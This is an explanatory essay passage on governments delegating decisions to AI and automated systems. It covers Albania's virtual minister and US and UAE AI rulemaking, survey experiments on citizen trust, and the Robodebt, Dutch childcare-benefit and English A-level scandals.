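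A year later, there is little public evidence that Diella decides tenders. Rama told the UN General Assembly that his government had created it to make public services more accessible and the state more accountable, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026). That purpose fits the chatbot better than it fits a minister who awards contracts. The agency that built Diella is under investigation over an alleged scheme to rig tenders, as ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports. The allegation is unproven, but it points to an obvious weakness in the plan, which is that the people who configure the software can still be bribed.

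Hasanaliaj (2026) asks in *Albania's AI Turn* who is in charge when algorithms shape decisions. On paper, Prime Minister Edi Rama is, because the presidential decree that appointed the government made him responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister.

### AI and regulations in the United States

American agencies have gone further in practice. In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Transportation Department planned to write regulations with a version of Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work. One employee took this to mean that staff would proofread Gemini's drafts. The department's chief lawyer, Gregory Zerzan, said that "we want good enough" and that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes.

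In the demonstration, Gemini produced something that looked like a notice of a proposed regulation but seemed to lack the text of the regulation. By then the department had used AI to draft one aviation rule, which it had not yet published. Two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted the department's claim to be leading a wider effort, and one called it marketing.

Most of the other reported uses are more modest. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to judge whether a public comment supports or opposes a proposed rule, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026). In July, the Transportation Department's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said AI's role in rulemaking included digesting tens of thousands of comments, according to Smith's *DOT Cuts Software Timelines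 From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI* (2026). The Treasury has a tool that can do more, identifying regulations to rescind and drafting the documents, according to *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026).

The boldest plan came from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team first associated with Elon Musk. Notice & Comment reports that it proposed using AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. By the deadline, nowhere near half had been rescinded. FedScoop's source could not tell from the documents whether the AI tool SweetREX had led to any housing rule being written or repealed.

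A person still has to approve each regulation. Under the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since May, a quality officer and agency lawyers review every draft, and the Secretary of Transportation, who is confirmed by the Senate, approves it for issue. Heads of agencies such as the Federal Aviation Administration exercise the Secretary's power to make rules. Reviewing offices normally have seven days to comment on a draft. That may be enough at the present pace, but not if drafts start to arrive every 20 minutes. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that the law requires officials to do more than proofread, but the courts have not yet tested that argument.

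### AI-assisted lawmaking in the United Arab Emirates

The United Arab Emirates wants to use AI for laws as well as regulations. In April 2025 its cabinet, led by Prime Minister Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, created a Regulatory Intelligence Office. Its AI system is meant to connect federal and local laws with court rulings and data on public services, and then suggest amendments. The government predicted that this would make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Sheikh Mohammed later announced that another AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026.

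Both systems are advisory. The cabinet still proposes federal laws, the rulers of the seven emirates ratify them, and the president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signs them. The Federal National Council can only give advice on bills, and the rulers appoint half its members. Emirati voters therefore had little influence for AI drafting to reduce. Faster drafting could matter more in a country with a powerful elected parliament, because members would have less time to read each bill.

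### How this differs from a central bank

Central banks and automated systems both put distance between a politician and a decision, but in different ways.

| | Bank of England and interest rates | Typical automated system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mandate | An Act of Parliament and a published target | Spread across laws, software settings and contracts |
| Public reasons | Published minutes | Often none, or a text written afterwards |
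| Named decision-makers | Nine people with recorded votes | An official who signs, and designers whom few can name |
| Reversibility | Parliament can change the law | A minister can switch it off, if staff can still do the work |

Governments delegate to central banks and to automated systems for different reasons. A government gives its central bank independence because investors might not believe its own promises about inflation. Ministers have no similar reason to give up control of a fraud model, and the usual arguments for using one are speed, cost and consistency. The minister generally keeps full legal power over the system and could change its threshold for flagging claims tomorrow, so if she tells a claimant that the computer decided, she is denying a power she still has.

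It is harder to get public reasons for a decision from software than from a person. A committee member who votes for a rate rise can explain why and answer questions about it. A language model can produce a fluent explanation of any regulation in seconds, but the explanation may not describe how anyone reached the decision. Bridget Dooling, a law professor at Ohio State University, argues in an abstract published in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026) that people who want to challenge rules because they were written with AI cannot tell which ones to challenge, since American agencies do not disclose this. *Federal Employees’ AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* (Ramzanali and Mullins, 2026) argues that agencies also escape oversight if they keep no record of their exchanges with AI.

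Automated systems should be easier to reverse than delegation to an independent institution, since no treaty or statute protects most of them. Australia's government ended Robodebt, its unlawful automated scheme for recovering welfare payments, without having to abolish such an institution. But reversal also takes people who know how to do the work. The Dutch grants office replaced its case officers with form processors, then began to do without the form processors too. The US Transportation Department had a net loss of nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 staff, including more than 100 lawyers, in the year before its plan to use Gemini to write rules became public. The administration's federal workforce cuts caused those losses, not AI, but a future Secretary who wanted people to write the rules again would still have to hire and train them first.

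## How citizens react to government by AI

A minister cannot easily switch off an automated system if nobody is left who can do its work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, expected citizens to object to this dependence once they knew about it, and tested the idea in Britain. People who read about AI making public services faster trusted government more but felt they had less control. When they also read about the risks, both their trust and their sense of control fell.

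### Three tensions

Wuttke and colleagues treat an AI system as one more agent in the chain of delegation, with the public as the ultimate principal. Software has no interests of its own in their account, but biased data or a badly chosen objective can still lead it away from what the principal wanted. *Principal–agent issues when governments embrace AI* (2026) uses the term "delegation drift" for a similar problem. Wuttke and colleagues identify three tensions that make this kind of agent hard to control:

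- Assessability is about whether anyone can understand a decision. A tax office may not know why its system flagged a particular return.
- Dependency is about whether the government can take the task back. After years of automation, it may have neither the staff nor the knowledge.
- Contestability is about whether people can challenge a decision and have it changed. A right of appeal is worth little if AI also reviews the appeals.

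Central banks raise some of the same problems, because a principal cannot easily supervise an agent that is much better at the task.

Wuttke and colleagues think using AI in government could lead to "failure by success". In their scenario, AI brings quicker tax refunds and lower costs, so the government uses more of it and employs fewer people. Citizens then discover that they can't understand or challenge the decisions and that the change is hard to reverse, and they lose trust in the government.

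### The British experiment

The team recruited 1,201 people in the United Kingdom through the online panel Prolific and analysed the answers of 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of public services, one each on tax returns, welfare applications and bail decisions, and saw a randomly chosen version of each. In one of the five versions people did the work, and in another AI did it and brought benefits such as speed and consistency. The other three versions repeated these benefits and added a paragraph about dependency, contestability or assessability. In the dependency version for tax, the agency had laid off many of its auditors, and nobody left could work out why the AI was making mistakes with self-employed people's returns.

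After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. One of the two statements about control was that "anonymous forces beyond my control" made the decisions that affected their lives.

| Description | Trust in government | Loss of control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI with benefits | 3.71 | 4.50 |
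| Benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| Benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| Benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

Describing the benefits of AI raised trust by half a point and perceived loss of control by 0.36 points. Adding a paragraph about any of the risks lowered trust to about half a point below its level under human officials. The share of people above the midpoint for loss of control was 45.4 per cent under human officials and 81.6 per cent in the dependency version. The paper also gives 45.4 per cent as the share in the human version who wanted more AI, so one of these figures may be an error. However, the averages show the same large rise in perceived loss of control.

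Between 66 and 71 per cent of those who read about a risk wanted the government to use less AI. Among those who read only about the benefits, 23 per cent wanted it to use more, about half the share in the human version. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that the AI described had already met most of the demand.

### Did AI cause the loss of control?

These are large effects for a single paragraph, but the paragraphs were strongly worded. The tax paragraph on contestability described "an anonymous machine" making the most important decisions and a system that had become "a dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus". Participants who then agreed that anonymous forces controlled their lives may partly have been repeating what they had just read. Repetition cannot fully explain the results, because the other risk paragraphs had similar effects without using the phrase "anonymous machine".

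The experiment also had no version in which human officials gave no reasons and made appeals nearly impossible. Such a description would probably have lowered trust too, so the risk paragraphs cannot separate dislike of AI from dislike of bad administration. The version with only benefits is better evidence that AI itself matters. People still felt less in control when AI did the work, even though this version contained no criticism of AI and the human version was full of delays and mistakes. The effect was modest, and in the welfare case alone it fell just short of statistical significance. Two of the three risk paragraphs also had no significant effect on trust there compared with human officials.

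The results also cannot show which of the three tensions matters most. In a pilot with 301 other people, each risk paragraph raised all three concerns. The contestability paragraph increased agreement that the government could no longer function without AI by 1.31 points, not much less than the 1.57 points for the dependency paragraph. Participants seem to have reacted to a general impression that humans were losing control of government. A better appeals process might therefore ease the other concerns too, but the experiment did not test any remedies.

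"Failure by success" is a prediction about what happens over years, whereas the experiment compared people who had read different texts minutes earlier. The experiment suggests how citizens would react if they learned about these problems, but they may never do so. Many people do not know who is responsible for controlling inflation, and they could just as easily fail to notice who or what assesses benefit claims.

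Wuttke and colleagues did not ask about voting either. Someone who feels that anonymous forces run the country might not vote, or might vote for a party that promises to bring back human officials. Steiner's British survey linked lower turnout to the belief that government had little influence over the economy. AI could affect turnout differently, because it may make a government more capable while its citizens feel less able to control it.

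### Experience and information

People may respond differently to an algorithm that has made a decision about them. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) describes how Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv tested this with more than 1,500 American workers on an online job platform. The workers learned that either an algorithm or a human manager had decided whether they would get the better-paid task that most of them wanted. Several days later, they answered a seemingly unrelated survey about using AI in public policy.

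Having an algorithm as a boss did not change workers' views on AI in government, even when it had denied them the better task. Workers under the algorithm were less satisfied with their assignment and put in less effort, so they had noticed it. Perhaps they saw no connection between public policy and a small online job, which would be easier to forget than an algorithm that stopped someone's benefits.

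Information had more influence. As part of the job, some workers read expert comments about AI and others read expert comments about fashion. Workers who read mostly positive comments about AI were 12 percentage points more likely than the fashion group to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building. Mostly negative comments reduced support by 8 points. Even initially sceptical workers became more favourable after reading positive comments, but views on using AI for parole hardly changed. The experiment was run in early 2023, when only 15 per cent of the participants were familiar with ChatGPT, and people who now use AI every day may be harder to persuade.

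General reassurance seems to work less well. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, describes a Belgian experiment in which information about ethical AI had little effect on trust or support for a policy. People's existing trust in government and privacy concerns were better predictors. The comments that Margalit and Raviv's participants found most persuasive made specific claims, for example about accuracy, which may be why they had more effect.

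Opinions of AI also depend on what people compare it with. Florian Stoeckel and colleagues asked more than 11,000 people in eight European countries how likely they would be to face discrimination when applying for a public-sector job. According to the University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*, people who considered AI first worried more about human recruiters, and those who considered human recruiters first worried less about AI. A scandal over biased officials might therefore make AI more acceptable.

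### When people prefer AI

Some people prefer an algorithm to a person even for decisions about how to distribute money. In *Ruled by robots* (2024), Marina Chugunova and Wolfgang Luhan had participants choose whether a human or an algorithm would redistribute money among them, and over 60 per cent chose the algorithm. Fear of human bias did not explain the choice. Yet participants viewed the decisions made by humans more favourably.

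Surveys also find that many people have a high opinion of AI's judgement. In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025), 58 per cent of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives. In a later survey by the same organisation, of 1,103 people in 69 countries, 36.6 per cent thought AI could do better than elected representatives. The samples and wording differed, so the lower figure does not establish that support fell.

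Far fewer people wanted AI to govern. When the later survey asked how they would most like their community to make decisions, only 3.7 per cent chose an AI that decided for them, while 49.7 per cent chose an AI that helped them understand the issues and left the decision to them. Most (65.8 per cent) said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it made more accurate decisions than humans. The participants were mostly young and used to being online, so they were probably more comfortable with AI than the general public. Nearly half said one of the main things stopping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing, so they were not simply content with ordinary politics.

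People are more willing to let AI share power with politicians than to let it decide alone. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a study in which more than 60 per cent of participants approved of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest. An earlier experiment with 572 people, *Artificial intelligence for political decision-making in the European Union*, compared politicians, AI and a combination of the two. Participants rated politicians alone highest on input legitimacy, because they thought ordinary people had the most access to them. They rated the combination about as highly as politicians alone on procedure and results, but tended to see AI alone as illegitimate.

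Candidates who promise to let AI govern have won few votes. An "AI mayor" candidate in Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, lost support between elections and received only 516 votes in 2022. This is weak evidence of how citizens view government by AI, because voters may have regarded the candidate as a novelty.

### Trading control for better results

In a conjoint experiment, Laszlo Horvath and colleagues had 2,143 people in Britain choose between systems for processing immigration visas and parking permits. Human involvement made a system more acceptable, but cost and accuracy mattered more, according to the University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens' acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness*. An appeals system and greater transparency also helped. For parking permits, participants wanted less human input when officials would have had a lot of discretion.

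Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, more directly varied how much control people kept in three experiments on investing and dating with 841 participants. In one, 211 British adults chose between a human expert and an algorithm to invest part of their income. Each offered an expected return of either 3 or 21 per cent, and either gave advice or invested the money without asking. Across all the combinations, people had no significant preference for the human, which is evidence against an automatic dislike of algorithms. They cared about returns and about having the final say. In the three experiments overall, how people weighed benefits against control depended on the context.

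Claimants are in a weaker position than these investors because they cannot choose another benefits office. Taxpayers also receive much of the saving from automation, while wrongful refusals harm claimants. Welfare claimants in Britain and the United States are less willing than other people to accept AI that makes decisions faster but less accurately. People who do not claim benefits tend to overestimate how willing claimants are. A government that designed a welfare system around average public opinion could therefore misjudge what claimants want.

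### AI compared with human experts

Partisanship can increase support for AI much as it increases support for independent central banks. In *Ad Machina*, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel surveyed about 2,500 Americans in the summer of 2024 on whether AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first appointed Jerome Powell, the Fed's chair at the time, and Joe Biden had reappointed him, so the researchers could truthfully tell some participants that a president from their own party had appointed him, and others that one from the opposing party had.

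Support for AI was higher when participants read that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. One version of the abstract of DiGiuseppe's *Ad Machina* reports an effect as high as 60 per cent of a standard deviation, with a range of uncertainty from 27 to 94 per cent, and a later version reports over 45 per cent. Both figures apply only to people whose view of Powell's political loyalties changed because of the information, so the average effect across all participants would be smaller. The increase in support also does not mean that most people wanted AI to set interest rates.

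As in the August 2024 experiment on the Fed's independence, people seem to like delegation partly because it stops their opponents from making the decisions. If so, government by AI will appeal most to voters whose party has just lost an election and so can't introduce it.

König thinks people who favour government by experts are likely to be more open to government by AI too, since both are justified by competence rather than party politics. König notes that in 2008 more than half of people in 19 of 27 EU countries had a positive view of decision-making by experts. Chiru and Enyedi found that people with low external efficacy, who doubt that government responds to them, were more likely to want experts in charge. It is less clear whether the same people are drawn to AI, because the Collective Intelligence Project's participants often felt unheard but still wanted to make decisions themselves.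 Only 8.4 per cent wanted another human to decide for their community, so most were rejecting delegation to anyone, human or machine.

Some objections apply specifically to machines. At least 45 per cent of every demographic group in the Collective Intelligence Project's survey agreed that humans should decide because they are affected by the decision and AI is not. A central banker, by contrast, pays the same prices as everyone else and can lose a job in a recession. People may also object to the conduct of the company that supplies the AI. In the assessability version of the British experiment, the manufacturer refused to reveal how it had trained the system, and people may have resented this as much as the use of AI. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint experiment in seven countries, found that citizens generally preferred public regulation of AI to self-regulation by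 companies. The experiment covered how AI should be regulated rather than whether it should make government decisions, but people who hold that view are unlikely to be reassured by a minister who cannot explain a decision because the supplier keeps the details secret.

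## Automated welfare and exam scandals, and the politics that followed

Participants in survey experiments react to short written descriptions of automated systems. In Australia, the Netherlands and England, governments used systems that wrongly deprived people of money or university places. All three governments eventually backed down, England's after four days and Australia's after more than four years. Only the Dutch system used machine learning, and the central error in Australia's came from simple division.

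### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and student benefits report their earnings each fortnight, and their payments depend on those earnings. Robodebt is the popular name for a scheme that compared these reports with income records from the tax office. It began as a pilot in 2015 and had at least four official names by 2019, according to Services Australia, the agency that now pays benefits. The tax records showed a person's total earnings over a long period but not how much they earned each fortnight. The software spread the total evenly across fortnights, a method called income averaging, and treated any amount above what the person had reported as undeclared income.

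Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits with no earnings. She reports all of this correctly.

averaged income = (13 × 2,000 + 13 × 0) / 26 = A$1,000 a fortnight

The software now assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefit. Imagine, to keep the rules simple, that the benefit is A$600 and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100:

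false overpayment = (1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450 a fortnight

false debt = 13 × 450 = A$5,850

Averaging also understates her income while she was working, but she received no benefit then, so nothing offsets the false debt. The method is reliable only for people with steady earnings. Many people on benefits have casual or seasonal jobs, and students are especially likely to be affected, according to Austaxpolicy, because the academic year and the tax year don't line up.

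The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for a debt she says he did not owe.

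Challenging a debt was hard. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes letters that did not explain how the debt had arisen and, for some periods, had no phone number. People had to find payslips or bank statements, sometimes from years earlier, to prove that they owed nothing.

Lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised in 2014 that averaging did not comply with the law, but the proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention this. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* concludes that Mark Withnell, a manager at the department that ran the scheme, intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing that proposal. It also concludes that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman,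 an independent watchdog, when it examined Robodebt in 2017.

Community Legal Centres Australia notes that tribunals also rejected averaging in individual cases. The tribunals did not publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not learn from them. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 but continued for almost three more years, according to the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

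Lawsuits stopped the scheme without a judge deciding a contested case. Legal aid lawyers helped two women, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, to sue. The government cancelled Masterton's debt before the court could rule on it. In November 2019 it conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful and stopped relying on averaging alone. In May 2020 it promised to refund or cancel 470,000 debts, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Supplementary Submission Inquiry into Centrelinks compliance program* records.

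### Compensation and blame in Australia

A class action brought a further A$112 million in 2021. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, saw little evidence that ministers or officials had known the scheme was unlawful. The Royal Commission, which a new Labor government set up in 2022, could demand emails and question ministers. Its July 2023 report made Murphy's view much harder to defend. It found that Scott Morrison, social services minister in 2015 and later prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which he denies.

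The new evidence led to a second settlement. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million will go to about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. The scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, over three times what it recovered from claimants.

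Personal consequences have been lighter. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it (Curtis, *National Anti-Corruption Commission drops investigation into six robodebt bureaucrats*). It later reversed that decision, and in March 2026 it cleared four of them of corrupt conduct. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions. In July a Services Australia employee alleged that she had been mistreated for taking part in the Royal Commission (Neilson, 2026, *Whistleblower alleges Services Australia threatened her over robodebt involvement*). The allegation is unproven, but if true, other staff will have learned that speaking up is risky.

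### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can claim much of the cost of childcare from the state. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office, which ran the benefit, wrongly accused tens of thousands of them of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). The law and the officials who applied it did more damage than the tax office's algorithm, though people often remember this as an algorithm scandal.

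The tax office read the law on repayment as all or nothing. If a mother had received €9,000 in a year but could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her own share, she had to repay all €9,000. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld this reading until October 2019, when it ruled that the law allowed smaller repayments.

From 2013 a learning model also gave each application a risk score, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model counted the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, which steered checks towards foreigners. The repayment rule would have ruined parents who made small mistakes even without the model. If the rule had been milder, parents whom the model wrongly flagged would have faced an intrusive check but not a huge debt.

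Officials made things worse in 2014 by stopping payments to hundreds of families because they suspected the childminding agency these families used. They also refused payment plans to parents they had labelled deliberate fraudsters, often on little evidence. In 2017 the national ombudsman said that the tax office had treated the families who used the agency unfairly and should compensate them. One of the tax office's own lawyers gave similar advice, which managers did not act on.

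The case became public through two newsrooms, RTL News and *Trouw*, and two members of parliament, Renske Leijten of the opposition Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt of the governing Christian Democrats. The government was very reluctant to give them information and often blacked out whole pages of the internal memos it released, according to The Loop's *The Dutch government has been rocked by scandal*. The junior minister responsible, Menno Snel, resigned in December 2019. A year later a parliamentary committee published the report *Unprecedented Injustice*, and on 15 January 2021 the whole cabinet resigned.

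Parliament shared the responsibility. The public administration scholar Martijn van der Steen said in Erasmus Magazine's *The benefits affair is also the consequence of a societal trend* (2021) that managers, ministers and the House of Representatives had all pushed for a tough line on fraud. Another parliamentary inquiry concluded in 2024 that those in power had been "blind to people, blind to justice". Social workers had removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, but this figure alone does not show that the debts caused the removals.

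Compensation went wrong too. The finance ministry paid €30,000 or more each to at least 20,000 parents who were not victims, despite warnings from officials, according to sources cited in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). If so, the mistaken payments total at least €600 million. The state had demanded excessive proof from parents for years, but it seems to have asked for too little evidence before paying compensation.

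### England's A-level grades

A-levels are the exams that decide most university places in England. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled the exams and told the regulator, Ofqual, to keep grades in line with previous years. Teachers estimated each student's grade and ranked the students in each subject. Because teachers tend to be generous, Ofqual adjusted the results with a formula:

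*P* = *C* + *r*(*q* − *p*)

*P* is the share of a school's students who would get a given grade or better in a subject, and *C* is the share who had done so in recent years. The formula raised or lowered *C* if the class of 2020 had done better or worse in earlier exams than its predecessors. Ofqual used those earlier results to predict the share for the class of 2020, *q*, and for its predecessors, *p*. *r* is the share of the class of 2020 whose earlier results Ofqual had.

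If 20 per cent of a school's students usually get an A or better, *q* is 30 per cent, *p* is 25 per cent and *r* is 0.8, then *P* is 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 24 per cent. In a class of 25, the top six students in the teachers' ranking get at least an A, and the seventh does not, however good she is. A brilliant student could therefore lose a grade because earlier students at her school had done badly.

The formula did not work for very small classes, so Ofqual used the teachers' generous estimates instead. Private schools have more small classes, and the proportion of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2 points at comprehensive schools.

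In July, Jon Coles, a former senior official, wrote to Williamson to warn him that the method was unfair, and a committee of MPs raised concerns about disadvantaged students. Scotland released results from a similar process on 4 August and abandoned them a week later. England still released its results on 13 August, and 39 per cent of grades were lower than the teachers' estimates. Students protested outside the education department, and many Conservative MPs heard from angry parents. On 15 August Williamson told *The Times* that there would be "no U-turn, no change". On 17 August he let students have their teachers' grades wherever these were higher.

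The reversal raised the share of A and A* grades to 38 per cent, compared with 25 per cent the year before, and universities had to find places for students they had just turned away. The head of Ofqual and the most senior civil servant in the education department lost their jobs within weeks, but Williamson kept his for another year.

### Why some reversals were faster

Michigan's MiDAS, an unemployment benefits system introduced in 2013, made much the same mistake as Robodebt by spreading quarterly earnings evenly over weeks, and it automatically accused people of fraud. The state later reviewed 22,427 of these findings and overturned 93 per cent. In Britain, faulty Post Office accounting software called Horizon showed money missing from local branches from 1999 onwards. Courts convicted more than 900 of the people who ran these branches, usually in prosecutions brought by the Post Office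 itself.

| | Time to reversal | How people found out | What could replace it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A-level grades | 4 days | All on one morning | Teachers' grades, already collected |
| MiDAS | About 2 years | One notice at a time | Checks by staff |
| Robodebt | Over 4 years | One letter at a time | Checks of payslips, at greater cost |
| Dutch repayment rule | About 15 years | One demand at a time | Smaller repayments |
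| Horizon | About 20 years, until a court ruling | One shortfall at a time | Nothing quickly |

Timing seems to matter a great deal. English students received their results together and could compare them with their classmates' results and their teachers' predictions. They also had an urgent deadline, because universities were filling up. Robodebt letters arrived individually and implied that the recipient had made a mistake. According to the Canberra Times opinion piece *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians*, thousands never challenged their debts because they did not imagine that the agency could be so wrong. The Post Office told many branch managers that nobody else was having problems.

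Social standing probably helped the students, since their parents came from every class and nobody thought the students had done anything wrong. Benefit claimants had to overcome a suspicion of fraud that politicians had encouraged. But in the Horizon case, many branch managers were respected in their villages, and this did not protect them once the Post Office had accused them of theft.

England's government could also reverse its decision at little expense, because it already had the teachers' grades and lost no expected income by using them. Australia's government was counting on savings from Robodebt, and admitting the error meant refunding hundreds of millions of dollars. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026), a study of 43 disputes over AI and other algorithms, also finds that having an alternative available is important. It concludes that challengers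 usually need several things in their favour at once, including visible harm, allies and a body that can enforce a decision.

Where victims are isolated, journalists, lawyers and opposition politicians have to connect their cases, which takes years. Lawyers sued Michigan in federal court in April 2015, and the state stopped making fully automated fraud findings later that year, but compensation took much longer. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists the US$20 million settlement under 2024. Courts can also prolong the harm, as the Dutch Council of State did, and as British criminal courts did when they trusted Horizon's figures. *Computer Weekly* reported on Horizon in 2009, and the High Court found serious faults in it in 2019. Parliament quashed the convictions as a group only in May 2024, less than five months after a television drama about the case drew millions of viewers.

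Opposition parties alone achieved little. Australia's Labor Party attacked Robodebt for years while the scheme continued, though Labor's victory in 2022 made the Royal Commission possible. These conclusions rest on five famous cases with overlapping causes, so they can't establish how much each cause contributed. Still, there is a marked contrast between exam results released on one morning and letters sent out over several years.

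### What happened to trust and votes

In June 2021 Bill Shorten (2021), then a Labor spokesman, complained that no Australian minister had lost a job over Robodebt, while in the Netherlands "the entire Government stepped down". The Dutch cabinet stayed on as a caretaker, however, and soon returned to power. Two months after it resigned, Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first in the election with 34 of 150 seats, one more than before.

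Polls had suggested as much. Just after the resignation, I&O Research (2021), a Dutch polling company, put Rutte's party, the VVD, on 42 seats, only one seat different from two weeks earlier. In February 63 per cent of voters still saw Rutte as a reliable prime minister, according to I&O Research's *De TK-verkiezingen van 2021* (2021).

The Dutch national election study has the best evidence on how the scandal affected votes. Van der Meer and Lubbers (2021), in *De Tweede Kamerverkiezing van 2021*, report that only about 15 per cent of voters said before the election that the scandal would affect their choice, and most of them already did not support the parties they held responsible. Voters blamed politicians even though software was involved. They held the VVD most responsible, followed by the Labour Party (PvdA), and named Rutte and other ministers. Van der Meer and Lubbers suggest that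 this blame hardly changed votes because many parties shared the responsibility and the pandemic had rallied people behind the government. Leijten's Socialist Party, which had done much to expose the scandal, lost five of its 14 seats.

Turnout was 79 per cent, 3 points lower than in 2017 but about average for the previous ten elections. Some non-voters said voting was pointless or parliament was unreliable, but the study does not connect these answers to the scandal.

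The scandal's effect on trust in government is harder to determine. Kanne and Driessen (2021), in *Vertrouwen in overheid na drie grote kwesties*, surveyed 1,448 people in early March 2021, and 71 per cent said that the scandal had damaged their trust. Yet 49 per cent trusted ministers, up from 45 per cent in 2018, and 49 per cent trusted members of parliament, up from 43 per cent. The pandemic may have raised trust by more than the scandal lowered it. Some respondents may also have said that their trust was damaged because they thought the scandal was disgraceful, even if their trust had not changed.

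A different affair hurt Rutte much more that spring. Notes from the coalition talks suggested finding Omtzigt a "position elsewhere", and Rutte denied having talked about him, which turned out to be untrue. Trust in Rutte fell from 54 to 25 per cent in a week, according to a survey of 21,000 opinion panel members in Klapwijk's *debat mislukte verkenning en rol premier Rutte*. Voters could easily understand an untrue statement by one man, whereas responsibility for the benefits scandal lay with several cabinets, parliament, the courts and the tax office.

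The political effects may also have come later. Omtzigt founded a party that campaigned on better government and won 20 seats in 2023, but lost them all in 2025. *Stable or variable distrust*, which followed Dutch people from 2008 to 2023, found that short-term falls in trust made them more likely to abstain or vote for anti-establishment parties. It did not study the scandal, but it suggests how a scandal that lowered trust could affect voting.

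There is even less evidence from Australia and England. Australia's government won re-election in May 2019, while Robodebt was still running, and lost in 2022, probably for many reasons. England's next general election came almost four years after the A-level reversal. An Australian Senate committee concluded in *Accountability and justice* that Robodebt had undermined many people's willingness to trust and use government services. This is plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether victims became less likely to vote or to feel that politics responds to them. Victims are a small share of the electorate, so even a large effect on them might not show up in national results.

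### One faulty system, or delegation itself?

Most of the anger did not extend to the wider question of what governments should delegate to software. Kanne and Driessen asked people who wanted further consequences from the Dutch scandal what these should be. The most popular answer, at 59 per cent, was that government should become more humane. Other options included sacking officials, barring former ministers from returning and improving the law, but no option concerned algorithms, so the survey could not measure demand for less automation. Some Dutch parties did argue that the state should not use AI until clear rules existed, but *Dutch Comfort* (2021) dates this demand to 2019, before the cabinet fell.

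In England the dispute did briefly change how grading was delegated. When the government cancelled exams again in January 2021, Williamson promised to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", and that year's grades came from teachers alone. But even in normal years, when marks come from papers students have written, exam boards use statistics to help set grade boundaries so that grades stay comparable from year to year. This practice continued when exams returned.

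Australia's inquiry dealt with automation most directly. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommends a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, plain explanations, a clear route to review and a body to audit the systems. These measures leave automation in place and are meant to make it accountable. The government accepted them at least in principle, but in March 2026 the independent MP Kate Chaney was still calling for stronger regulation, in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

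### Failures that stay hidden

These cases are a poor guide to how often automated systems fail. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of which ended with the organisation abandoning the system. It included only cases with enough public information to reconstruct what happened, so it could not include systems whose failures nobody had noticed.

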